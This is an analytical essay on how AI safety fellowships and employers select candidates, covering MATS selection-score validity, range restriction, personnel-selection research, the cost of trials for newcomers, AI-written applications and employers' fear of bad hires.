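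Mentors tended to agree with the scores. Among the applicants who reached them, mentors ranked 29% of those who scored in the top fifth of the whole track, but only about 5% of those in the bottom fifth. Still, 22 of the 147 people they ranked came from the bottom three fifths, even though only about a quarter of the applicants in that range reached a mentor.

MATS wants to use the composite as a hard cut-off in future. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends cutting roughly the lowest 30% to 40% of those who now reach mentor review, and claims this would not lose "anyone who had a real chance". The table beside it doesn't support this. Streams ranked 19% of people in the lowest tenth, 7% in the next, 30% in the third and 2% in the fourth, compared with 38% in the highest. The lowest three tenths contained 32 of the 130 ranked people in that sample, so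 cutting the lowest 30% would have removed about a quarter of the applicants whom mentors wanted.

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes some low scorers who reached the mentors by other routes. Fourteen got through because of their coding scores. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the ordinary way. Another 14 were trainees of Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs a separate selection process. All of them had failed MATS's central scoring, yet eight were ranked, mostly through Nanda's process. Perhaps Nanda had noticed abilities that the score missed, or perhaps mentors prefer people they know. These groups are tiny, but evidence about what happens to people whom a score would have rejected is rare.

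The same cohort also provides a real example of two tests that make different mistakes. About half of the applicants in mentor review took a test of research taste, which asked them to explain a fictional AI-related problem and decide what to investigate first. Alone, the test predicted mentors' rankings about as well as the composite did for the same people, with an AUC of 0.63. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the taste test to the composite raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67. Two independent tests of that strength should reach about 0.68 together, so these two probably overlapped very little. Adding the coding test raised the AUC by only 0.01. The gain from the taste test could still be due to chance, since its margin of error just includes zero.

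MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that applicants caught cheating on the test had high scores, but mentors seldom ranked them. Selection worked in these cases because someone had noticed the cheating. If many applicants use AI undetected, such a test will measure ability less well each year.

### Do high scorers turn out to be better fellows?

Mentors' rankings are guesses about applicants, and a selection score can match them just because both give weight to the same impressive CV. Employers mainly want predictive validity, which is how strongly a selection score correlates with later performance. Correlations run from −1 to +1, and at zero the score doesn't help predict performance.

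MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares these ratings with scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test that applicants to three cohorts took.

| Cohort | AUC for predicting admission | Correlation with mentors' later ratings | Fellows rated |
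|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Applicants with high coding scores were more likely to get into MATS, but once admitted they did no better than the other fellows. The samples were so small that each correlation between coding score and performance could easily be off by 0.25. Pooled, the correlations come to about −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.23 to +0.05. A strong positive relationship among admitted fellows is therefore very unlikely, and MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

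The rest of the application did somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that it accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings (R-squared) among 57 fellows in the seventh cohort, 34% among 67 in the eighth and 26% among 55 in the ninth. MATS's overview summarises this as "at most ~25%", although two of the three figures are higher.

The true figures are probably lower still, because a model with many predictors and few people will fit some of the noise. MATS lists five predictors for the seventh cohort: the coding score, level of education and three counts of skills found in the CV. For the later two cohorts it adds four more, which are reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. By chance, five meaningless predictors would explain about 9% of the variation among 57 people, and nine would explain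 14% among 67 people and 17% among 55. The standard adjustment for this reduces MATS's three figures to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

Human reviewers' judgements seem to have been the most useful part of the selection process. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18% of the variation in two cohorts, while a language model's counts of skills in each CV explained 5% and 6%. The composite score is more elaborate than those counts, but in May 2026 nobody could compare it with mentors' ratings because the tenth cohort had only just started.

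Applications also somewhat predicted who would later publish research. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78. The strongest predictor in the two most recent cohorts was a reviewer's score for the applicant's earlier publications. But two of the four samples had fewer than 30 people, and MATS tested its models on the same data it had used to build them.

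### Why a useful test can look useless

Only admitted fellows get ratings, so nobody knows how the other applicants would have done. Measuring only people who passed selection weakens correlations, an effect called range restriction.

Imagine ten applicants who take a test and then, unrealistically, all do the job for a year.

| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
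| Later performance | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

Across all ten candidates, the correlation between score and performance is 0.93. An employer that hires the top three scorers gets the three best workers. But if it compares scores with performance among those three alone, the correlation is −0.5, because the top scorer performed worst of the three, and the employer might well scrap an excellent test as a result.

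Admission on several criteria makes this worse, because a person with a poor coding score will usually get in only if something else about them is unusually good. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, one fellow describes scoring 435 out of 600 on a later coding test, apparently near the bottom of the range, with no machine learning experience on their CV. They still got a place with OpenAI's safety team, and thought their essay had got them the interview. If many low scorers have compensating strengths like this, they will perform as well as the high scorers, even if coding skill helps everyone.

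The effect can completely hide a real relationship. Suppose scores on a coding test correlate at 0.2 with performance across all applicants. A programme admits the top 10% according to an overall impression, which correlates at 0.5 with both coding score and performance. Among the people it admits, the correlation between coding score and performance will be almost zero.

MATS's results are therefore compatible with a coding test that is modestly useful across the whole pool. They make it hard to believe that the test is very useful, and they are good evidence against using it to choose between two applicants who both nearly got in. MATS still uses coding tests. It tells applicants for the January 2027 cohort to expect a 20-minute reasoning test and, if they advance to the empirical work test, a coding assessment of three to five hours.

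Range restriction also limits what MATS could learn from an outside check. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that required applicants to complete a five-hour research engineering task. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only +0.05 between the composite and the task results. But just 87 people completed the task, all chosen from an already selected group, and the true correlation among them could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to +0.26.

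Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found similar results in MD-PhD programmes, which train people as both doctors and researchers. No measure of applicants, alone or combined with others, predicted how students did in the programme or how much research they did later, even when the study compared the top and bottom fifths. As at MATS, the study could follow only people who had got in.

### How good are the ratings?

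If mentors rate fellows badly, even an ideal selection test will seem to fail, and there is some reason to think they do. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for between 60% and 69% of the variation in the four ratings, compared with about 25% if the ratings had been unrelated. This is probably a halo effect, where a mentor who likes a fellow's work rates everything highly. Some fellows may be better at everything, but domain skill and mission alignment are quite different qualities. If it is a halo effect, the ratings mostly reflect one general impression, formed by mentors who may have chosen the fellow themselves.

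MATS also had reviewers grade the research plan that each of these fellows wrote during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between those grades and mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. The grades were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published anything. Either some of these measures are very noisy or they capture different kinds of success, and a selection process can't predict all of them well.

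This also makes it hard to tell whether MATS has become better at selecting people. Average ratings barely changed over four cohorts, and MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* suggests this is because quality depends more on who applies than on how MATS chooses. That may be right, but in the same analysis, the share of fellows rated at least 8 out of 10 rose from 25% in the eighth cohort to 40% in the ninth, when MATS added a partial central review. The rating method also differed between cohorts, so the rise is weak evidence that the review helped, though it still counts somewhat against the claim that nothing changed.

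### Two student groups that checked their scores

Two university effective altruism groups have run the same kind of check on a smaller scale. Both interviewed applicants for an introductory discussion course, which they called a fellowship.

For years, the group at Yale advised other groups to be selective. Then its organisers noticed that a few people who had barely got in were becoming some of its most active members. They compared interview scores with later engagement, ranked on a scale from dropping out of the course to becoming the group's president. Over four rounds, the correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The organisers withdrew their advice and decided to accept everyone above a basic standard.

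Other people objected that the group had run into range restriction. One pointed out that height has little to do with pay among professional basketball players, yet teams are right to choose tall people. The organisers replied that they had turned away few interviewees in some rounds. In each of the two spring rounds, for example, they interviewed 22 people and admitted about 15. That is a reasonable answer for those rounds, but the samples were so small that the true correlation for summer 2020 could have been anywhere between −0.60 and +0.51. The organisers' stronger argument was that the interviews took a lot of time and had shown no benefit in two years.

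The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) got a better result. Its total application score explained about 35% of the variation in participants' overall performance, which combined their engagement with the quality of their contributions to discussion. Nearly all of this came from the interview and how much applicants already knew about effective altruism. Marks for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment didn't help predict performance. With the best possible weights, the score would have explained 69%, but the group worked out those weights afterwards from the same few people, so the weights would probably predict much less well for the next intake.

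The LSE interview predicted how well people discussed things on the course, which may be because the interview was itself a similar group discussion. The total score did not predict engagement, the outcome Yale had measured, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. LSE's result may overstate how well the interview predicts discussion, because facilitators judged both the interviews and the later discussions and might have kept a good opinion of applicants they had liked at interview. Neither group measured job performance.

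### The record of ordinary hiring

Psychologists have studied selection in ordinary jobs for about a century, with far larger samples. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the combined results of that research in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and concluded that most selection methods work less well than psychologists had believed.

Earlier summaries overstated how well the tests worked because they corrected too much for range restriction. Researchers estimated how much selection had narrowed the range of scores in studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job. They then applied the same large correction to studies that tested existing staff, which make up about 80% of the total. But employers had seldom used the test in question to hire those staff, so the range of their scores had usually not narrowed much.

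*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the revised estimates with the standard ones from 1998. The last column below uses the revised estimate to calculate the chance that the higher-scoring of two random applicants would be the better worker, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
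|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same scored questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The figure for ability tests may be lower today. A later analysis of 113 studies from this century, which Sackett and colleagues cite, puts it at 0.23. Oh, Le and Roth have criticised the new method, arguing that range restriction can matter among existing staff too. Sackett and colleagues accept this for cases where an employer hired at most one in ten applicants using something very similar to the test, but they doubt that many of the studies involved such hiring. AI safety fellowships are often that selective, so range restriction could be more serious for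 them than in most of this research.

The validity of structured interviews also varies widely around the average of 0.42, from about 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings, partly because some employers design and score them much more carefully than others. An AI safety organisation that writes its questions hastily is unlikely to reach the average.

Selection predicts performance better when it combines methods. Six common methods together reach a validity of about 0.61, which means they explain about 37% of the variation in performance. MATS's raw figures of 8% to 34% are therefore not unusually bad. The comparison is rough because the general estimates include a correction for unreliable performance ratings and MATS's do not. The correction matters a good deal because Sackett and colleagues mostly assume that ratings have a reliability of 0.60, and at that level even a perfect test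 could explain only 60% of the variation in them.

Years of experience barely predict performance, yet many job advertisements in AI safety ask for them. A minimum may still be sensible where a beginner couldn't do the job at all. The methods near the top of the table are harder to use with beginners, because a work sample or a knowledge test requires someone who can already do some of the job, and a newcomer will learn much of it after being hired. Employers therefore have weaker ways to judge the junior applicants who make up so much of the pool.

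### Removing the weak and ordering the strong

Selection is quite good at removing clearly unsuitable people but close to useless for ranking the best few. Suppose an employer gives 100 applicants a structured interview with a validity of 0.42, the highest average in the table. The top scorer has roughly a 95% chance of being a better worker than the bottom scorer. That chance falls to 79% against someone in the middle, 65% against the person who came tenth, and 55% against the person who came second.

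MATS's experience fits this. After analysing its selection process, MATS concluded that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". It also used a language model to suggest which applicants suited which streams. Streams almost never ranked anyone the model had advised against, but they ranked only about 3% of those it recommended. The first result is less impressive than it sounds because 91% of applicants were not ranked by any stream, so random rejections would also have matched the streams' decisions at least nine times out of ten.

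Mentors also want different things, so there may be no single correct ranking of candidates. At MATS, mentors who study the inner workings of models favoured mathematics and research skill, while those who work on controlling and overseeing models favoured software engineering and soft skills. Groups that test models for dangerous abilities were slightly less likely to rank applicants with higher marks for soft skills, other things being equal.

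An employer with one post and ten strong finalists will therefore reject several people who would have done the job as well as the person it hires, and it can't reliably tell which ones. The fellow who joined OpenAI's safety team had applied to nine MATS streams, and eight rejected them. Astra and OpenAI's own safety fellowship had also rejected them.

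## Who pays to find out whether an unproven candidate is good?

An employer learns most about a candidate by working with them for a few months, which costs far more than reading an application. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did this with twelve candidates for research analyst jobs in 2018. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes a CV screen, three paid work tests and an interview, followed by a three-month paid trial. The hiring team usually couldn't tell whether someone would suit the job until about two months into the trial.

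Four of the twelve trialists got jobs, and Open Philanthropy hired a fifth person without a trial because they had done so well on the work tests. Trialists who got no offer were due three months' severance pay. If all eight took it, Open Philanthropy paid 60 months of salary to choose four people, or 15 months for each. Muehlhauser writes that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share the organisation's aims. Open Philanthropy could try only a few of them, and didn't expect to run another trial of that size soon.

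### What employers spend

Vetting is everything an employer does to judge a candidate before committing to them. Few employers publish how long it takes. The most detailed recent account comes from Mieux Donner, a small French charity outside AI safety that directs donations to other charities. It received 424 applications in 2026 and hired three people. *From job posting to hire* reports a total of about 160 staff hours: 20 to design the process, 40 to advertise the jobs and 100 to review candidates, although its figures for each review stage add up to slightly more than 100.

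| Stage | Candidates | Staff time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written application | 424 | 5 minutes | 35 hours |
| Practical exercises | About 175 | 7 minutes | 20 hours |
| Working session with staff | 27 | 70 minutes | 32 hours |
| Final interview | 9 | 70 minutes for each of two interviewers | 21 hours |

Recruiters in AI safety report spending between 30 seconds and five minutes on each application. At that rate, screening the 670 applicants for the special projects post would have taken between 6 and 56 hours.

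A more thorough process takes much more staff time. The Effective Altruism Foundation spent about 400 staff hours on an older hiring round with 66 applications, or about six hours per application, compared with 23 minutes at Mieux Donner. Two people scored each of an applicant's 13 long answers, and the finalists spent a week working with the team. The round led to two job offers and one extended trial.

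GovAI usually has three or four hiring rounds open at once, and growing numbers of applications have left it short of people to vet them, according to *Hiring Manager*, its advertisement for someone to run recruitment. Its hiring team had two people and was expected to grow to three or four.

### What applicants spend

Applicants together usually spend more time on a hiring round than the employer does. Researchers who interviewed experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety made a rough estimate that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for a job, the people who don't get it spend 1,996 of the 2,000 hours. Even if nine in ten applications were machine-written and took no time, the other 50 applicants would still spend 200 hours.

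The arithmetic is right, but four hours each may be too high or too low. Mieux Donner asked for half an hour at the first stage and an hour and a half at each of the next two. By those figures, its applicants spent roughly 500 hours in total. They averaged only a little over an hour each because most left early. But official times can be far too low. ERA once asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on its form, and the 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average. ERA had 556 applicants for what became 31 places. They would have spent about 1,100 hours in total at two hours each, or about 3,800 at 6.8 hours each. The higher total is probably an overestimate, because the survey covered only successful applicants, who may have taken more care than the rest.

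Applicants who reach later stages spend even more time. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, hired one person from about 145 applicants. According to its *Hiring retrospective*, 24 of them did a two-hour work test and five did an 11-hour trial, for a total of 103 hours. One senior professional trying to enter AI safety went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

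Some employers pay applicants for work tests, as Open Philanthropy did, but hardly any pay them to fill in an application form, which makes it easy to ask for too much. If an extra essay question takes half an hour, 500 applicants spend 250 hours on it in total, while the employer needs about eight hours to read the answers at a minute each.

### Why employers try too few newcomers

Even an employer with plenty of time to vet candidates may prefer to let someone else do it. The first employer to try an unknown person pays for the trial and bears the loss if it goes badly. If it goes well, other employers soon hear about it and can offer the person more money.

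In Terviö's 2009 model, an employer can discover a newcomer's talent only by giving them a job, and everyone in the industry then learns the result. Workers can't pay for their own trial, and they can't commit to staying at an agreed wage afterwards.

Suppose an industry has 120 jobs, and the value of a newcomer's work is spread evenly from 0 to 100 a year, so the average newcomer produces 50. After one year, everybody knows how good each newcomer is, and those who stay can work for eight more years.

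An employer can hire a newcomer for whatever that person could earn elsewhere, which the model assumes is the same for everyone. Rivals bid up the pay of proven workers until it reflects their ability, so someone who turns out to be worth 90 will earn 40 more than a newcomer, who is likely to produce 50. The employer that discovered the worker's ability makes no profit from it. It therefore values a newcomer only for what they are likely to produce this year, and at equal pay would prefer a proven worker worth 51.

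As a result, everyone who proves better than 50 stays in the industry. Each year employers try 24 newcomers, and 12 of them stay. The other 96 jobs go to proven workers, who average 75, and the whole workforce averages 70.

The industry would do better to keep only people above 75, because someone worth 60, though better than the average newcomer, fills a job that employers could use to look for someone worth 90.

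| | Newcomers can't pay for a trial | Newcomers can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ability needed to stay | 50 | 75 |
| Newcomers tried each year | 24 | 40 |
| Newcomers who stay | 12 | 10 |
| Average ability of the workforce | 70 | 75 |
| Extra pay for the ablest worker | 50 | 25 |

Newcomers would be willing to pay for this by accepting a lower wage at first. With the higher standard, a newcomer has a one in four chance of staying and earning an average of 12.5 a year above the outside wage. Over eight years, that chance is worth an average of 25, so newcomers could accept 25 less in their first year and break even. An employer would then be equally happy with a newcomer and a proven worker worth 75. But most people can't live on very little for a year, and an employer can't legally hold someone to a low wage for the next eight years.

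*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö, 2022) later looked for the effect among English football managers, whose results are public. It found that more than a fifth of the experienced managers whom clubs hired were worse than the average recent newcomer, and about 40% fell below the standard that would have given the best workforce in the long run. The first figure is higher than the model predicts, since even a selfish employer should prefer an average newcomer to a manager known to be worse. Clubs may also have been afraid to hire unknown managers, or misjudged the experienced managers' records.

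AI safety partly fits the model, because it is a small field where people hear about good work quickly, and frontier companies can outbid the charities. But a charity that wants to reduce AI risk should be fairly content if another safety organisation hires the person it discovered, because the work still gets done. That ought to make AI safety charities more willing than football clubs to try newcomers, although they still have to pay for the trial themselves.

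Some newcomers to AI safety bear the cost of their own trial by working unpaid, as they do at SPAR. This favours people with savings, and it doesn't always help. One experienced professional offered to volunteer and still found it hard to get in. An unpaid worker needs as much supervision as a paid one, and senior staff have little time to provide it.

### An employer who hired at random

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Pallais tested whether employers were overlooking good newcomers. She invited people on oDesk, an online freelance marketplace, to apply for data-entry jobs of up to ten hours. Of the 3,767 who applied and asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random and compared them with the 2,815 she didn't hire.

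Everyone who did the work received a public rating from one to five. In half of the hired group, people rated four or above also received a detailed public comment on their speed, accuracy, punctuality and ability to follow instructions. Others with reasonable ratings got one polite sentence, as was usual on the site.

Being hired helped newcomers a lot. Over the next two months, 30% of those who could get only the polite sentence found other work on the site, compared with 12% of the newcomers Pallais hadn't hired, and their average earnings were $27 instead of $10. The same treatment made no clear difference to people who already had a record on the site, but detailed comments raised that group's average earnings from $101 to $187.

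Ten hours of typing is too little to teach anyone much, so the gain probably came from giving other employers information about the workers. The timing supports this, because employers showed no extra interest while the jobs were under way, when they could see that someone had hired these people but couldn't yet see their ratings. They began to hire more of them as soon as the ratings appeared. The information could also hurt workers. When a comment revealed that someone had missed the deadline, that person earned about $35 less over two months.

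Each hire cost Pallais an average of $16.64 and raised the worker's earnings over two months by about $20. The worker received all of that gain, so an ordinary employer would have had no reason to pay for it. Total employment rose in the kinds of job the experiment affected most, so the new recruits did not simply take work from others. Pallais estimated that the benefits to the whole market exceeded the costs. She had not randomised that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than her other results.

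The experiment is good evidence that employers can overlook capable newcomers, but AI safety employers couldn't easily copy it. Pallais could measure typing speed and errors within ten hours. Open Philanthropy needed two months of work, paid at a professional salary, to judge a research analyst.

oDesk already had a partial solution of its own. Established freelancers could run agencies that vouched for newcomers in return for a share of their earnings. Pallais cites research by Stanton and Thomas, who found that agency members were much more likely to get a first job, but that membership stopped helping once they had ratings of their own.

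### Fellowships as shared trials

Fellowships do something similar in AI safety, except that the newcomer doesn't pay. MATS scheduled its autumn 2026 fellowship for 28 September to 4 December and offered each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. Over nearly ten weeks, that comes to about $29,000 per fellow, not counting housing, meals, an office and the mentor's time. An employer that later hires the fellow can ask the mentor how the fellow did, without having paid for the fellowship. The fellowship is also a little longer than the two months that Open Philanthropy needed.

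Some employers run the trial themselves. Anthropic, for example, has a fellows programme and has made full-time offers to many of its fellows. A company that can outbid most rivals has less reason to fear losing the people it discovers, which may be partly why it is willing to pay.

If fellowships solve the problem in Terviö's model, more people will finish one without getting a job in the field. In the example, 30 of the 40 newcomers tried each year leave under the better arrangement, compared with 12 of 24 under the worse one. A large number of disappointed fellows therefore doesn't by itself show that fellowships are failing. They do fail if employers can't learn which fellows did well, and MATS mentors' ratings seem to reflect little more than a general impression. Teichman's report for MATS recommends that mentors use a standard evaluation.

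Fellowships also have to choose among people they don't know, and they reject most of them. The bottleneck therefore moves from employers to fellowships, and applicants need some earlier evidence of ability to get in. MATS found that references from AI safety organisations were more strongly linked with selection than any other kind of reference applicants gave. People who have already proved themselves to someone in the field therefore have an advantage in getting into programmes meant to test unproven candidates.

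Some applicants may be better suited to other work. Kairos and Constellation argue that ambitious juniors choose research fellowships because employers recognise these programmes, and then become researchers even when the work doesn't suit them.

### Applications written by AI

A tailored application used to be some evidence of ability and interest because it took effort to write. With AI, it now takes almost none. Recruiters in AI safety say that machine-written applications are a growing problem, and that some CVs match the job description too closely to be believable. One recruiter spoke to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

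MATS ran its summer 2026 applications through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text is machine-written. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. The share flagged ranged from 7% for one writing sample to just over half for the technical governance questions.

On the question that most people answered, streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer Pangram flagged as AI-written and 9.7% of those whose answer it classified as human-written. MATS calls this an implicit penalty, but says it can't tell whether anyone marked people down for using AI or whether the flagged answers were simply weaker. Pangram also makes mistakes, especially with people who use AI to correct their English. The 5.1% is about 22 people, or one in eight of those ranked, so a ban on AI use enforced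 with Pangram would have excluded some applicants mentors wanted.

Mieux Donner found signs of unedited AI text in about one application in six. That is well below MATS's share, probably because a human reader looked for clumsy phrases rather than every trace of AI. Mieux Donner judged answers mainly on quality, and set its scale so that a typical ChatGPT answer would get five out of ten. None of the seven people who pasted in an answer unchanged got past the first stage, while 16 of the 43 who left in an awkward phrase or two did.

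The best evidence on how this affects hiring comes from Freelancer.com, another marketplace for freelance work. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely cover letters for coding jobs matched the job description. Before language models became common, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favor these letters, because the people who wrote them were more likely to finish the job. Once language models were in wide use, tailored letters no longer predicted who would finish, and employers gave them much less weight.

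Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which cover letters carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case because employers could judge workers only by their prices and public profiles, and the profiles predicted ability very poorly. Uninformative letters would do much less harm to an employer that uses work tests and interviews.

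In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied how employers on the same site behaved after the site gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which is based on past jobs, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hires or wages in the first five months.

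For newcomers, the move towards reputation may matter more than the loss of the letter. If AI safety employers react the same way, they will rely more on past jobs, fellowships and references, which an unproven candidate doesn't have. They could use work tests instead, but models can do many of those too. Mieux Donner expects it to get harder and harder to find a task that a talented person can do in half an hour and AI can't. It advises employers to try their tasks on the newest models the day before a round opens.

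### Letting AI read them

Language models can also do the first reading, as they did at MATS in summer 2026. Reading the 2,203 applications at five minutes each would have taken a person 184 hours. A model can apply the same written criteria to all of them without fatigue.

MATS's figures give no sign that its language models favour text written by other models, since applicants with flagged text had slightly lower composite scores than the rest. But the scores missed some people whom mentors wanted, and MATS has not shown that its models do better than its earlier human reviewers. To check, it would have to rescore past applicants with the full new criteria and compare the results with how those people did as fellows.

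A human reader's mistake affects only one employer's applicants. If many employers screen with similar models and similar instructions, they could all reject the same unusual but able person, and applying more widely would no longer help much.

The time saved depends on the number of applicants, and is large for a fellowship with thousands. At Mieux Donner, the first reading took about 35 of the 160 hours, so a model that did all of that reading would have left more than three quarters of the work.

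## Why would an employer rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire?

Even after careful testing, an employer is usually still unsure about an applicant. If a bad hire would do much more harm than a good hire would help, the employer can be right to reject someone who would probably do the job well.

Suppose a good hire benefits the organisation by *G*, a bad one harms it by *L*, and *p* is the chance that the candidate is good. An empty post counts as zero for now. On average, hiring brings a benefit of *pG* and a harm of (1 − *p*)*L*. Hiring is therefore better than leaving the post empty when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* must exceed *L*/(*G* + *L*).

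If a bad hire does as much harm as a good one does good, the employer needs to be more than 50% sure that a candidate will be a good hire before filling the post. If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold is 75%. At four times it is 80%, and at nine times it is 90%.

In the earlier example with 500 applicants, about five passed both independent tests, and each of those five had a 77% chance of doing the job well. An employer that thinks the loss from a bad hire is three times the gain from a good one would make an offer, but an employer that puts it at four times would leave the post empty. The second employer rejects all five, although about four of them would have done well, and can honestly report that it found nobody it was willing to hire.

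Hiring this candidate is worthwhile only if the loss from a bad hire is less than about 3.3 times the gain from a good one. Nobody can estimate that ratio so precisely, so two sensible employers could easily disagree about the same person.

The rule also helps explain why hiring takes so long. Passing a third independent test would raise the candidate's chance of being a good hire to 98%, enough for either employer. The more an employer fears a bad hire, the more reason it has to add another stage, at least while each stage measures something new.

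### What a bad hire can cost

A large company can cope with one mediocre employee, but a start-up may fail because of one, according to *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, whose author has hired for effective altruist organisations for over ten years. Technical AI safety groups are typically small too, so one bad hire may be a tenth of the staff.

The most immediate effect of a bad hire is to take up other people's time. The EA Forum user poppinfresh, who has made such hiring decisions, lists the consequences as another hiring round, pay for useless work, and hours spent sorting out problems instead of doing other projects. The time for a hiring round is fairly easy to estimate. One like Mieux Donner's takes about 160 staff hours, or a month of one person's work. The hours that managers spend on a struggling colleague are harder to count, and no AI safety employer appears to have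 published a figure. Those hours matter most where experienced supervisors are scarce.

A bad hire can also drive good colleagues away. The best measurement comes from ordinary service work. *Toxic Workers* (Housman and Minor, 2015) studied more than 50,000 hourly staff at 11 companies. About one in twenty lost their jobs for serious misconduct, such as harassment or violence. Each cost the company an average of $12,489 in replacing colleagues who left. A worker in the top 1% for output, by comparison, saved it $5,303.

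If those two figures are *L* and *G*, an employer should be at least 70% sure of a candidate before hiring. If the good hire is only in the top quarter, where the saving was $1,951, the threshold rises to 86%. The people dismissed for misconduct also worked faster than average, so a speed test would have favoured them.

These numbers don't carry over well to AI safety. The $12,489 leaves out lawsuits and lower morale, so the true loss was probably larger. But even the best service worker can serve only so many customers, while one excellent researcher may be worth several ordinary ones, which would make *G* larger too. Most bad hires are also slow or unsuited to the job, and do less damage than people who do something seriously wrong.

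Other possible harms are more specific to this field, and are supported mostly by argument. An organisation that disappoints Coefficient Giving may have few other funders to ask. A group that tests models for dangerous abilities may hold results it doesn't want to publish, and firing an employee who leaked them would not undo the leak. Someone who doesn't share the organisation's purpose may gradually shift its work towards other goals. The charity behind the early talent surveys argued that organisations with unusual moral views are especially exposed to this risk, because common sense won't lead a new colleague to the same decisions as the rest.

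All of these are plausible, but nobody appears to have measured how often they happen or how much damage they do. In one of the few first-hand accounts, from Lightcone, a candidate on trial made a decision that caused something like a site outage, which was harmful but hardly a catastrophe. An AI safety employer that puts the loss from a bad hire at three or four times the gain from a good one is therefore relying on its own judgement.

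### What the 2026 interviews found

The most direct evidence that some employers prefer a vacancy comes from the 2026 interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field. Seven of them described hiring in AI safety as conservative. The interviewers also recorded accounts of employers who explicitly preferred an unfilled post to the risk of hiring the wrong person.

The applicant who spent eight months on an eight-stage process did two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. They would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior job in another industry. Another applicant spent weeks on forms and work tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted. The second case looks more like disorganisation than caution, since an employer that fears a bad hire should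 read the evidence it has collected.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The remarks about caution came from applicants, and those who have been kept waiting or turned down have reason to think employers are too careful. Most of the professionals came forward after the interviewers published an article about how hard it is to enter the field, which probably attracted people who had found it hard. The interviewers were trying to enter the field themselves. They didn't separate the people who had found work from those still looking, and they spoke to only seven people on the hiring side.

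However, employers described the same caution in Teichman's interviews for MATS. Those interviews were mainly about technical research, while the 2026 professionals mostly wanted other kinds of work, so the caution is probably not limited to one type of job.

Some employers move much faster. Draganov and Robertson (2026), in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, describe how Arcadia Impact, a non-profit in London, built a new alignment team in about four months and hired seven researchers to start together. It paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal, then graded the proposals anonymously. Draganov thought this test and the references would have been enough to judge research ability, and that the interviews mainly helped judge fit. The team had only just started, so it was too early to tell whether any of the seven hires was a mistake.

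### What an empty post costs

Claire Zabel led an Open Philanthropy team that funded efforts to bring people into work on the long-term future, including AI safety. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), she listed hiring too slowly among her mistakes. She thought she should have accepted slightly more doubt about whether candidates would suit the work, and been more willing to let go of those who didn't. In the comments, she added that her team had been much more cautious than the average effective altruist organisation, which she thought was more cautious than similar employers elsewhere.

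Zabel's team committed about $17 million in 2019 and about $60 million in 2021, when it had four people. She believed it could double its giving several more times if it hired more strong grantmakers. If so, each unfilled grantmaking post was delaying millions of dollars in grants a year. But she also warned that the amount given away is a poor measure of the good it does, so the loss was probably smaller than those sums suggest.

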